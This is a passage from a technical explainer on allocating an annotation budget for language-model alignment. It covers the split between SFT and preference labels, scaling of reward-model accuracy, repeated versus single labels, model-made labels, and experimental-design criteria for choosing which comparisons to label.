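| Llama, helpfulness | 5% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Llama, instruction following | 5% | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5, instruction following | 5% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Llama, helpfulness | 10% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Llama, instruction following | 10% | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5, instruction following | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

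The trials are clearly worth running at the stricter tolerance. At 10% their advantage is smaller, and for Qwen it disappears. A fixed 25% share, which *Balancing the Budget* favours for large budgets, might have been a stronger baseline.

 

Five runs of a one-billion-parameter model, each on 10,000 examples, took about 100 minutes in total on one graphics processor (GPU) and cost roughly $2.10. A single run of the 8-billion-parameter model took about as long. Trials on the small model plus one final run on the large model therefore take about 200 minutes, compared with about 500 for testing all five shares on the large model.

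### When the prices differ

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on maths and summarization with demonstrations costing one, two, five and ten times as much as preference labels. The region generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive, and it still carried over between model sizes. A developer who pays experts to write answers may therefore have more freedom to divide the money according to practical matters such as the writers' availability.

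The region can also be very narrow. In one test, the researchers treated GPU time as the budget. A DPO example takes two to three times as much GPU time as an SFT example, so they counted each demonstration as using half as much of the budget as a preference label. On maths, the one-billion-parameter Llama model had only one near-optimal share, even at a tolerance of 10%. The 8-billion-parameter model's region covered only 13% of the range at a tolerance of 5%, and 25% at 10%. The same share was best at every model size, so it transferred perfectly.

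The price ratio is the only part of that calculation specific to GPUs. A buyer whose demonstrations cost half as much as preference labels would face the same narrow region on this task and could lose more by guessing.

### The tolerance applies to the score, not the improvement

A developer pays for labels to improve a model, but the tolerance is a percentage of the model's total score, including whatever it could do before training. If $P_0$ is the untrained score and $P^*$ the best trained score, a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ forgives the loss of

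$$\frac{\varepsilon P^*}{P^* - P_0}$$

of the improvement. The 7-billion Qwen 2.5 model scored about 2.0 on helpfulness before training and about 2.3 after it. A 10% tolerance accepts any score above 2.07, which forgives 77% of the improvement. Even a 5% tolerance forgives 38%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the wide region here may partly reflect how little the model had left to gain.

In Li's maths results, the better of the two 7-billion-parameter models scored 83.9%, so a 10% tolerance would accept any score above 75.5%. That model scored 75.8% before Li trained it, so spending nothing would have counted as near-optimal.

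Helpfulness scores pose an additional problem because they come from a reward model and so have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to every score would raise the best Qwen score to 12.3, and a 10% tolerance would then allow a loss of 1.23, four times the whole improvement. The width of the region on this task therefore depends partly on an arbitrary zero point.

Measuring the tolerance against the improvement solves both problems:

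$$P(N,r,B) - P_0 \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\,(P^* - P_0).$$

For Qwen on helpfulness, a 10% tolerance would then require a score of 2.27. However, when the improvement is small, ordinary variation between runs can exceed the tolerance. Wang and colleagues ran most configurations once, and repeated them three times only for Llama on maths and summarization, where the general trends held. A developer who uses the stricter rule should repeat the small-model runs, which take little compute, and treat shares as tied when their scores overlap across runs.

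### The trials save computing but not labels

The procedure tests every share at the full budget, and that takes far more labels than the final run. With a budget of 10,000 examples, the 100% share needs 10,000 demonstrations and the 0% share needs 10,000 preference labels. The three shares in between can reuse these, but the developer still has to own 20,000 items to decide how to buy 10,000. In general, testing shares from $a$ to $b$ requires

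$$bB + (1-a)B = (1 + b - a)\,B$$

worth of labels. Testing only the shares from 25 to 75% brings the bill down to one and a half budgets.

At the crowd prices in *Balancing the Budget*, the 10,000 extra items would cost at least $5,000. Using the small model saves 300 GPU-minutes, or about $6, compared with running all five trials on the 8-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues didn't have to pay for the extra items because they used public datasets. A developer who paid for 20,000 items would also have little reason to train the final model on only half of them.

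Running the trials on a smaller budget uses less data, but would probably lead a developer to choose too many demonstrations, because the best share tends to move towards preference labels as the budget grows. With 2,500 demonstrations and 2,500 preference labels, a developer could test all five shares at a budget of 2,500 and still have half of the 10,000 items left to buy, so the final SFT share could be anything from 25 to 75%. However, rankings are unreliable below 5,000 examples.

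The full procedure makes more sense for a team that already has many labels or will train several models on the same data. It also makes more sense when the final model is so large that each run costs thousands of dollars, although there is the least evidence at that scale that results from a small model transfer.

### Borrowed and model-made labels

A developer can avoid most of the annotation bill by running the trials on public datasets or on labels from another model. At the GPT-4o prices in *Balancing the Budget*, 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 preference labels for maths would cost about $34. However, the best split for these substitute labels may differ from the best split for the labels the developer will buy.

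How much preference labels help depends on their quality relative to the demonstrations. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) trained several base models on demonstrations from GPT-3.5 and then on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The preference stage raised win rates by more than ten points in many cases. When GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations, the preference stage added little or nothing.

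People often judge text better than they write it, which puts human writers in the position of GPT-3.5 here. In that case, trials with demonstrations from a strong model would make SFT look too good and preference labels too weak. Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human feedback.

Model-made labels can also make the split seem less important than it is. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, gains from model-made data levelled off early. The researchers suspect that new examples added little because one small model had generated them all and one judge had labelled them. If gains have already levelled off in the trials, several splits may score alike only because the extra data no longer improves the model.

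Public datasets have a different weakness, which is that some make models worse. In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026), a study of models that learn to call outside software, models trained on a dataset called Glaive scored 64.8% on another dataset's test, while untrained models averaged 73.7%. A developer who used Glaive to plan for that test might conclude that SFT is harmful, when the problem is the dataset. These effects were largely consistent across model sizes, so a developer can detect a bad dataset cheaply by testing a small model both before and after training.

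A dataset with similar prompts isn't necessarily a good substitute either. Banerjee and colleagues drew their helpfulness test from the same source as one of their human datasets, yet models trained on that dataset did worse on it than models trained on HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed explicit guidelines.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on simulated labels. It ranked training methods using human feedback and again using feedback from language models. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but one of the two mismatches concerned the number of demonstrations. Human judges preferred a model trained on 10,000 demonstrations to one trained on 52,000, by win rates of 44.3% to 40.7%, while simulated judges favoured the model trained on the larger set, by 39.2% to 36.7%. Chance could explain either gap, but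 a developer comparing splits has to interpret differences this small.

Simulated labels can also have too little noise. When Dubois and colleagues took all their labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, win rates kept rising with further optimization against the reward model. With human labels, over-optimization eventually made win rates fall. The simulation reproduced that fall once they used 13 different simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Trials that include a reward model should add similar noise, or they may overstate what preference labels can do.

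People can judge the results of the trials, whatever labels the trials use for training. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 for human judgements of one model on 805 prompts. At that price, judging one model for each of the five shares would cost about $1,200, much less than a second budget of human labels.

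## How many preference labels to buy and how to spread them

After choosing an SFT share, a developer can spend the rest of the money on preference labels in several ways. At $1 a label, $9,000 pays for one judgement on each of 9,000 pairs or three judgements on each of 3,000. The pairs can come from thousands of prompts, or from a few hundred prompts with many answers each. The developer can also spend some of the money on better answers instead of more judgements, and can have a model label part of the data for about a hundredth of the price.

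### How quality grows with the number of labels

Anthropic published an early formula for the accuracy of a reward model, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the answer that people chose. For a model with $P$ parameters and $D$ comparisons about helpfulness, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}.$$

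Doubling the dataset adds about one percentage point if the logarithm is natural, and less than half a point if it is base 10. The formula fits only helpfulness data. Reward models trained on summary comparisons followed a much less regular pattern.

Developers care more about the policy's quality than the reward model's accuracy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the link between the two at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, in place of human annotators, to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and used the large one to track true quality.

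One of their two methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true quality followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how well the reward model guides the policy at first, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the penalty coefficient used earlier) measures how quickly over-optimization sets in. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where it equals $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the best achievable gain. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, so a developer can't avoid over-optimization by dropping the reward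 model.

More labels gave higher true scores and less over-optimization, but below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many labels helped substantially, while training four times on the same labels did not help. The 2,000 figure comes from noise-free labels and GPT-3 models, and may differ for human labels and current models.

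### How quickly the returns fall

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With $M$ comparisons and a policy that may drift from its starting point by a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}.$$

In this argument, the quality of each answer is a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers and gives no information about any others. The policy can do no better than pick the best of the answers covered, and the best of $m$ draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean. The limit on drift caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however many labels there are.

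The researchers tested the formula with labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons to train reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, which gives little reason to prefer one over the other. $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 80.3%.

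Under the $\sqrt{\log M}$ formula, going from 10,000 to 100,000 labels adds about 88% as much quality as going from 1,000 to 10,000, but costs ten times as much. One more label adds about a twelfth as much quality after 10,000 labels as after 1,000. The formula also implies that a developer with more labels can let the policy drift further, though not by much, since a hundredfold increase from 1,000 to 100,000 labels raises $\log M$ by two thirds.

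Two features of the experiment limit its use for planning. The researchers selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy. They also used 300 pairs per prompt throughout, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts. A buyer who collects one pair per prompt may see a different curve.

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) also found weak returns, but to policy-optimization prompts rather than labels. Scores on reasoning tests rose early in policy optimization and then flattened, although the reward kept rising. Adding more reward-model data, in this test mathematics solutions marked right or wrong, continued to help. With the reward model fixed, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for one with 200 billion.

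Returns also depend on what the labels are about. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the forum network StackExchange, using readers' votes as labels. More data steadily improved detection of deliberately flawed answers and, mainly in the larger models, judgements of correctness. It did not consistently improve results on tests of subjective preference. The researchers' explanation is that the reward models gave less weight to style as training data grew, while some of those tests reward it. A developer who wants to match one group's taste may therefore gain little from millions of labels that reflect another group's.

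Forum votes can still replace some of the first labels a team would buy. Pretraining reward models on these votes improved their results after fine-tuning on human preference datasets of 7,000 to 800,000 labels, and the gains were largest when labels were scarce. The choice of forum also matters. With 800,000 pairs from each source, models trained on StackExchange beat those trained on Reddit on all five benchmarks, which fits the poor results that Banerjee and colleagues got from Reddit data.

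### Paying for more careful labels

Adding poor-quality labels may not improve a reward model. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) added 12 million unchecked public preference pairs to their training data and got no improvement over their initial reward model. When they filtered the data with human and model judgements, about 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

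They also tested how much help annotators should get, starting from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0.

| What annotators had | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging that pair | 1.1 |
| Also a full protocol with search engines, code execution and AI assistants | 3.2 |

The same annotators worked on different data in each condition, and the choice of data alone could change scores by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain could therefore come from the choice of data, but the 3.2-point gain is too large to be explained that way. Careful checking takes longer, which raises the price per label. But when the returns to quantity are logarithmic, a developer with tens of thousands of labels can give up half of them and lose little performance, and better instructions may well more than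 make up for that loss.

### More prompts or more answers per prompt

Annotators can rank several answers to one prompt or compare two answers to each of many prompts. Suppose reading a prompt takes two minutes and reading an answer takes one. Comparing a pair then takes four minutes and yields at most one bit of information. Ranking four answers takes six minutes and yields up to 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders. But those bits all concern a single prompt and may not help with others.

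Experiments seem to disagree about which matters more. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, fixed the number of answers to be ranked at 48,000 and divided them in three ways. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model did best with fewer prompts and longer rankings:

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Pairwise comparisons | Score, trained on rankings | Score, trained on top answers only |
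|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 2 | 24,000 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| 16,000 | 3 | 48,000 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| 12,000 | 4 | 72,000 | 57.5 | 56.1 |

A reward model ranked the answers. Longer rankings contain more comparisons, which could explain part of the gain. They are also more likely to include a good answer, which would explain why the model being trained improved even when it used only the top-ranked answer.

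Hou and colleagues found the opposite when they trained reward models on up to 11,000 mathematics questions with 5 to 40 solutions each. For datasets of equal size, having more questions worked better than having more solutions per question.

The two results are compatible if the benefit of extra answers shrinks quickly, since Song and colleagues tested no more than four. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) supports this reading. With the number of annotations fixed, two answers per prompt gave win rates of 59 to 60% over the SFT model, while four and eight gave 60.3% and 60.6%, differences too small to matter. With 128 answers per prompt, which left a sixty-fourth as many prompts as two answers did, the win rate fell to 51.6%. A sensible default is two to four answers per prompt on as many different prompts as possible, ranking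 more answers when the prompt takes a long time to read.

### One label per pair or several

Repeating a label is a common way to deal with unreliable annotators. Suppose each annotator picks the better answer 70% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others. If three annotators judge one pair, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.$$

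Taking the majority of three labels per comparison instead of buying one raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4% at triple the price. A developer can get the same accuracy with an average of 2.42 labels by asking a third annotator only when the first two disagree, which happens 42% of the time.

The same money could buy one label on each of three different pairs. The table compares how many bits of information three labels give about which answers are better.

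| Accuracy of one label | Three different pairs | One pair, all votes kept | One pair, majority only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.087 | 0.084 | 0.064 |
| 70% | 0.356 | 0.305 | 0.247 |
| 90% | 1.593 | 0.862 | 0.816 |

Labeling three new pairs once each gives more information than labeling one pair three times, at every level of annotator accuracy. At 70% accuracy, the new pairs give 44% more information than a majority vote on one pair and 17% more than the three votes kept separately. A developer can easily keep the votes separate by entering the pair in the training data three times, once for each annotator's label. Repeated labels waste the most when annotators are accurate, because a second label then usually matches the first. New pairs also cover more prompts, a benefit not included in the table.

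A reward model can average out labeling mistakes across different pairs. Aouad and colleagues prove this for a design that compares each answer once with each of many others and scores it by the share of comparisons it wins. No pair needs a second label, because one wrong result changes that share only slightly. In their experiments with 33.6% of labels wrong, close to the 70% case, quality still grew with the number of comparisons in much the same way.

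Repeats can pay when the pairs themselves are expensive. Let $g$ be the cost of producing a pair and $c$ the price of a label. At 70% accuracy, three votes on each pair give more information per dollar than one if

$$\frac{0.3053}{g+3c} > \frac{0.1187}{g+c}, \qquad\text{that is, if } g > 0.27\,c.$$

Two short sampled answers cost a fraction of a cent, far below this threshold. Two long agent rollouts at $1.50 each cost $3, so collecting three votes on the pair would be worthwhile if a label cost less than about $11. The true threshold for the cost of a pair is somewhat higher because new pairs also broaden coverage.

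Repeats also make sense in a test set, where one wrong label can distort every comparison between models. A small set of repeated pairs helps measure how often annotators agree and identify careless ones. But repeats help much less when the pair misleads people, such as a confident wrong answer next to a hesitant right one, because annotators tend to make the same mistake.

### Paying for better answers

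For DPO, the quality of the chosen answer in each pair matters most. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, collected five answers to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, already fine-tuned with SFT, on different pairs of these answers. They varied only the rejected answer in one set of runs and only the chosen answer in another. The win rates below are for 41,633 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, on a benchmark that corrects for answer length.

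| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Improving the chosen answer raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while altering the rejected one changed it by at most 2.9. In a further experiment, better chosen answers with a similar gap between chosen and rejected answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points, but a wider gap with identical chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4.

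The mathematics gives a reason. If chosen answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $\beta$ is again the penalty coefficient. An answer becomes likelier if it is more common among chosen answers than among rejected ones. When $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference policy, the result is exactly $\pi_w$, so the policy becomes as good as the chosen answers and no better. The researchers also compared DPO with plain SFT on the chosen answers, generating the rejected answers from the model in training. DPO won by only 37.6% to 35.8%.

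This is a good argument for spending some of the preference budget on improving the chosen answers. The cheapest way is to sample more candidates for each prompt and have a reward model shortlist the best for annotators. If even the best candidates are mediocre, the developer can pay annotators to edit the winner, which can then also serve as a demonstration. It makes little sense to pay for carefully written bad answers.

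A reward model graded the answers, so the results may not hold when people grade them. The experiments tested DPO rather than a separate reward model, which may need well-written but wrong answers among the rejected ones to learn to give such answers low scores. The effects were usually smaller on other benchmarks, and with another training dataset, every combination made instruction following worse than it was before DPO.

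### How many labels to leave to a model

Model-made labels are less reliable than careful human ones, but a developer can afford many more of them. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using yes-or-no questions about topics such as science and everyday situations. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model first on weak labels from a much smaller model and then on correct ones, and assumed that a weak label cost a tenth as much as a correct one.

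Weak labels alone did best when the budget could buy 64 correct labels or fewer. A mixture did best when it could buy between roughly 256 and 1,000, and correct labels alone did best above that. At a budget of 257 correct labels, the best mixture was 90% weak labels, which would mean about 1,220 weak labels and 135 correct ones. Weak labels are enough to teach the model roughly what the task is, but after that their mistakes limit further progress and correct labels become the better purchase.

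These thresholds don't transfer directly to preferences. The questions had correct answers that the large model often already knew, while a company's preferences may be new to it. A human preference label also costs closer to 100 times as much as a model label, so 10,000 model labels cost only as much as 100 human ones. Buying them takes little money away from human labels, and the main concern is whether the model labels do harm. They can when mixed in at random, as happened for one model in Banerjee and colleagues' summarization test.

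### Choosing which items need a person

The Allen Institute for AI developed a method for deciding which pairs should go to human annotators. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, describes how it works:

1. Collect both human and GPT-4 labels for the same pairs. The institute built a dataset for this purpose, MultiPref, with more than 10,000 items.
2. Make many versions of the dataset, each with human labels on different items and GPT-4 labels on the rest. Train a reward model on each version and test it on RewardBench, a public benchmark.
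3. Fit a regression that predicts the score from counts of the items that went to people, such as how many had long prompts or very similar answers. The regression includes squared terms, so the value of another human label of one type can fall as their number grows.
4. Predict the scores of many new combinations without training on them, and use the combination with the highest prediction.

On MultiPref, a mixture of human and model labels, about 37% of them human, beat human labels alone. Mixtures also beat human labels alone on other preference datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests this is because a model can handle the simple cases, while the hardest ones may be just as difficult for people.

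Fitting the regression requires both kinds of label on the same items, so a developer can't save 63% on the first dataset this way. The savings would come on later datasets, if the same pattern holds for them. The benchmark is another weakness, because a mixture that scores best on RewardBench may not produce a better policy. Liu and colleagues found in the Skywork study that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 didn't consistently improve scores on other benchmarks.

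*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model instead of a regression to look for labels that are probably wrong. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The researchers then sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o. They keep the labels with strong agreement, reverse those with strong disagreement, and send people the pairs ranked next to the reversed ones, where the disagreement is weaker. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the GPT-4o labels most likely to be right. The process repeats for several rounds.

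Human labels on 6% of a dataset of 161,000 dialogue pairs raised accuracy on test pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%. On 93,000 pairs of summaries, 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. These percentages still mean about 9,700 and 6,500 human labels. DPO on the resulting data gave these win rates against the SFT model:

| Labels used for DPO | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
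| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| "Human" labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The "human" labels here were edited using a reward model. The researchers trained it on the original human labels, then reversed the 25% of dialogue labels and 20% of summary labels that it disagreed with. They treated the edited labels as the correct answers, both for the simulated annotators and for the accuracy test. Reversing the labels improved DPO, so it probably removed real mistakes. But it also made the correct answers unusually easy for a reward model to learn, which favours a method that depends on one. With ordinary annotators, a developer should expect to need more than 6%.

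### Mistakes that model labels share

Human mistakes partly cancel out across many annotators, but a model tends to repeat its own. Suppose a judge model picks the longer answer whenever the lengths differ greatly, and this makes it wrong on 15% of pairs. Sampling it 32 times per pair, as Banerjee and colleagues did, removes random variation but not the bias toward length. More labels only strengthen this bias in the reward model, and policy optimization then produces longer answers.

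RLTHF showed that models' labelling mistakes are hard to remove without people. When the researchers ran five rounds with no human labels, accuracy stayed near the starting 75%. Votes from several different models can help, which is why Liu and colleagues combined models, but models trained on similar text may share the same biases. In the Skywork study, human filtering of pairs raised the reward model's score by 2.3 points, while filtering with model judgements alone raised it by 0.1. Showing the models similar pairs that people had already labelled added another 0.9 points to the model-only result, so human labels can also improve models' labels on other pairs.

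Sending only doubtful pairs to people misses consistent biases in the judge model, because the reward model trained on its labels strongly agrees with it on the affected pairs. RLTHF checks fewer than 0.1% of pairs in the region of strong agreement, which can reveal a gross misunderstanding but could easily miss a bias that affects one type of request. A developer should therefore reserve some human labels for randomly chosen pairs, including those on which the models are confident. If the true agreement rate is 80%, a random sample of 400 pairs estimates it with a standard error of two percentage points. A sample of 100 for each major type of request has a standard error of four points, which is enough to find a type on which the model is badly wrong.

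## Choosing which comparisons to label: experimental design

The Allen Institute's regression and RLTHF choose which pairs people label by surface traits, such as prompt length, or by signs of a labelling mistake. Neither method calculates how much a new label would improve the reward model. Experimental design, a branch of statistics, provides a way to calculate this before anyone labels the pair. The calculation is simplest for one type of reward model, which most proofs about active selection assume.

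### How much one comparison adds

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(x,y) = \omega \cdot \Phi(x,y)$, as in the robot experiments of Bıyık and colleagues. For a language model, $\Phi$ can be the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The developer freezes the network and learns only the weights $\omega$ from the labels. The number of features, $d$, is 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, according to the statistical survey by Liu and colleagues.

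Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label depends only on the difference between the features of the two answers:

$$z = \Phi(x,y_1) - \Phi(x,y_2), \qquad p = \sigma(\omega \cdot z).$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the annotator prefers the first answer. The second derivative of the loss on one label is $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$, where $zz^\top$ is the table of products of every pair of entries in $z$. When the loss curves steeply, even a small change in the weights makes the fit noticeably worse, so the labels pin the weights down. Adding the curvature from every label gives the information matrix:

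$$M = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top.$$

The inverse of $M$ approximates how much the estimated weights would vary if the developer repeated the labelling, so the variance of the predicted reward gap for a pair is about $z^\top M^{-1} z$.

A comparison provides little information if its result is nearly certain, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, or if the two answers are nearly identical, because $z$ is close to zero. Since $z$ appears twice in the formula, halving the difference between the answers cuts the information to a quarter. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two excellent answers with almost the same features. Comparing one of them with a worse but different answer would provide more information for the reward model.

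With a single feature of weight 1, the two effects combine as follows:

| Feature difference | Chance that the better answer wins | $p(1-p)$ | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.249 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.166 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.021 |

The best comparison for measuring this weight is one the better answer wins about 92% of the time. Following the common advice to label whatever the model is least sure about would mean choosing the first row, which is the worst. In practice the best difference is probably smaller, because annotators also make careless mistakes on easy pairs, which the Bradley-Terry model ignores.

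### Three design criteria

A label can sharpen the estimate of one weight and do nothing for the others, so "more information" needs a definition. Statisticians commonly use three:

- A D-optimal design maximizes $\det M$, the determinant of the information matrix. This gives the smallest region, by volume, that is likely to contain the true weights.
- An A-optimal design minimizes $\mathrm{tr}(M^{-1})$, the sum of the variances of the estimated weights.
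- A G-optimal design minimizes $\max_z z^\top M^{-1} z$, the variance of the reward gap that the model predicts worst.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) favors D-optimality because it spreads information across all the weights, and a poorly estimated weight can lead the reward model to rank answers wrongly. Unlike A-optimality, D-optimality also gives the same design whatever units the features are in, which is convenient because a network's internal numbers have no natural scale.

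Let $s_i$ be the share of labels that go to pair $i$, and let $V = \sum_i s_i z_i z_i^\top$, which leaves out the factor $p(1-p)$. By the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem of 1960, the shares that maximize $\det V$ (D-optimality) are exactly those that minimize $\max_z z^\top V^{-1} z$ (G-optimality), and the minimum equals $d$. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to rankings of several answers and shows that some optimal design needs at most $d(d+1)/2$ different lists.

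The theorem also implies that more features require more labels. If every comparison is close to even, $M$ is about $nV/4$ after $n$ labels, so the variance of the worst-predicted gap is at least about $4d/n$. With 4,096 features and 10,000 labels, that is 1.64, or a standard deviation of 1.28. An error of one standard deviation could make a tie look like a 78% preference. The limit on the number of lists doesn't help either, because it is 8.4 million. Mukherjee and colleagues compressed their features to 36 or 100 for their experiments, and a developer with a modest budget would have to do something similar.

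### Which of three pairs to label

Return to the customer with the late parcel, and suppose that a reply's quality depends on its politeness and its detail. The current estimates of their weights are 2 and 1. Earlier labels taught the reward model more about politeness, so the information matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which gives variances of 0.1 for the politeness weight and 0.5 for the detail weight. The developer can afford one more label and has three candidates:

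- A lopsided pair sets a warm, detailed reply against a curt, vague one, so $z = (2, 2)$.
- A near-duplicate pair has two replies with almost the same wording, so $z = (0.1, -0.2)$.
- A trade-off pair sets a warm but vague reply against a plain but detailed one, so $z = (1, -2)$.

A standard identity gives the determinant after one more label:

$$\det\big(M + p(1-p)\,zz^\top\big) = \det M \,\big(1 + p(1-p)\, z^\top M^{-1} z\big).$$

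For the trade-off pair, the predicted gap is $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 2 = 0$, so $p = 0.5$ and $p(1-p) = 0.25$. The variance of that gap is $1^2/10 + 2^2/2 = 2.1$. The determinant therefore grows by a factor of $1 + 0.25 \times 2.1 = 1.525$, from 20 to 30.5.

| Pair to label | $p$ | Variance of its gap | $\det M$ after | $\mathrm{tr}(M^{-1})$ after | Worst variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
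| None | | | 20.00 | 0.600 | 2.40 |
| Lopsided | 0.998 | 2.40 | 20.12 | 0.597 | 2.39 |
| Near-duplicate | 0.5 | 0.021 | 20.11 | 0.597 | 2.39 |
| Trade-off | 0.5 | 2.10 | 30.50 | 0.434 | 1.87 |

All three criteria favour the trade-off pair by a wide margin. If the estimated weights stayed the same, a second label on it would raise the determinant by another 34%, so the returns diminish but remain large.

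The lopsided pair has the most uncertain gap, so a developer who left out the factor $p(1-p)$ would label it, even though nearly every annotator would give the same answer. Liu and colleagues criticize earlier designs, including Mukherjee's and Scheid's, for omitting this factor. Mukherjee and colleagues compared their design with a more adaptive one and saw no benefit from the added adaptivity for pairs. The disagreement may be due to the size of the reward gaps. Mukherjee and colleagues assume bounds that keep every gap below 2, where $p(1-p)$ varies at most 2.4-fold. In the parcel example, the lopsided gap is 6 and $p(1-p)$ varies a hundredfold.

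A Bayesian alternative is to choose pairs by information gain. Bıyık and colleagues used this rule for robots, and *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies it to reward models in general. When each label provides little information, the rule ranks pairs almost exactly as the determinant does, because the information gain is then roughly half the increase in $\log\det M$.

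### Adding prices

A long legal memo costs more to judge than a two-sentence reply, so a buyer should compare information per dollar. The logarithm of the determinant is a convenient measure because the gains from successive labels add up. If pair $i$ costs $c_i$ to label, its value for money is

$$\frac{\log\big(1 + p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i^\top M^{-1} z_i\big)}{c_i}.$$

Suppose the trade-off pair costs $10, because the annotator has to check the delivery details, and the other two cost $1 each. The trade-off pair gives 0.042 per dollar, compared with 0.006 for the lopsided pair and 0.005 for the near-duplicates. It would remain the best purchase up to a price of about $71.

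The same reasoning gives a rule for dividing a whole labelling budget $B$. If the developer starts with no labels and can buy many of each kind, the best plan satisfies

$$\frac{p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i^\top M^{-1} z_i}{c_i} = \frac{d}{B}$$

for every pair that it buys. This is the equal-gain rule for demonstrations and labels, applied to individual comparisons. The last dollar spent on any pair adds $d/B$ to the logarithm of the determinant, so doubling the budget halves what the last dollar adds.

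### Choosing the annotator too

Liu and colleagues choose an annotator along with each pair. They give annotators a reliability $\kappa$, which can differ between topics such as law and music. A label then adds

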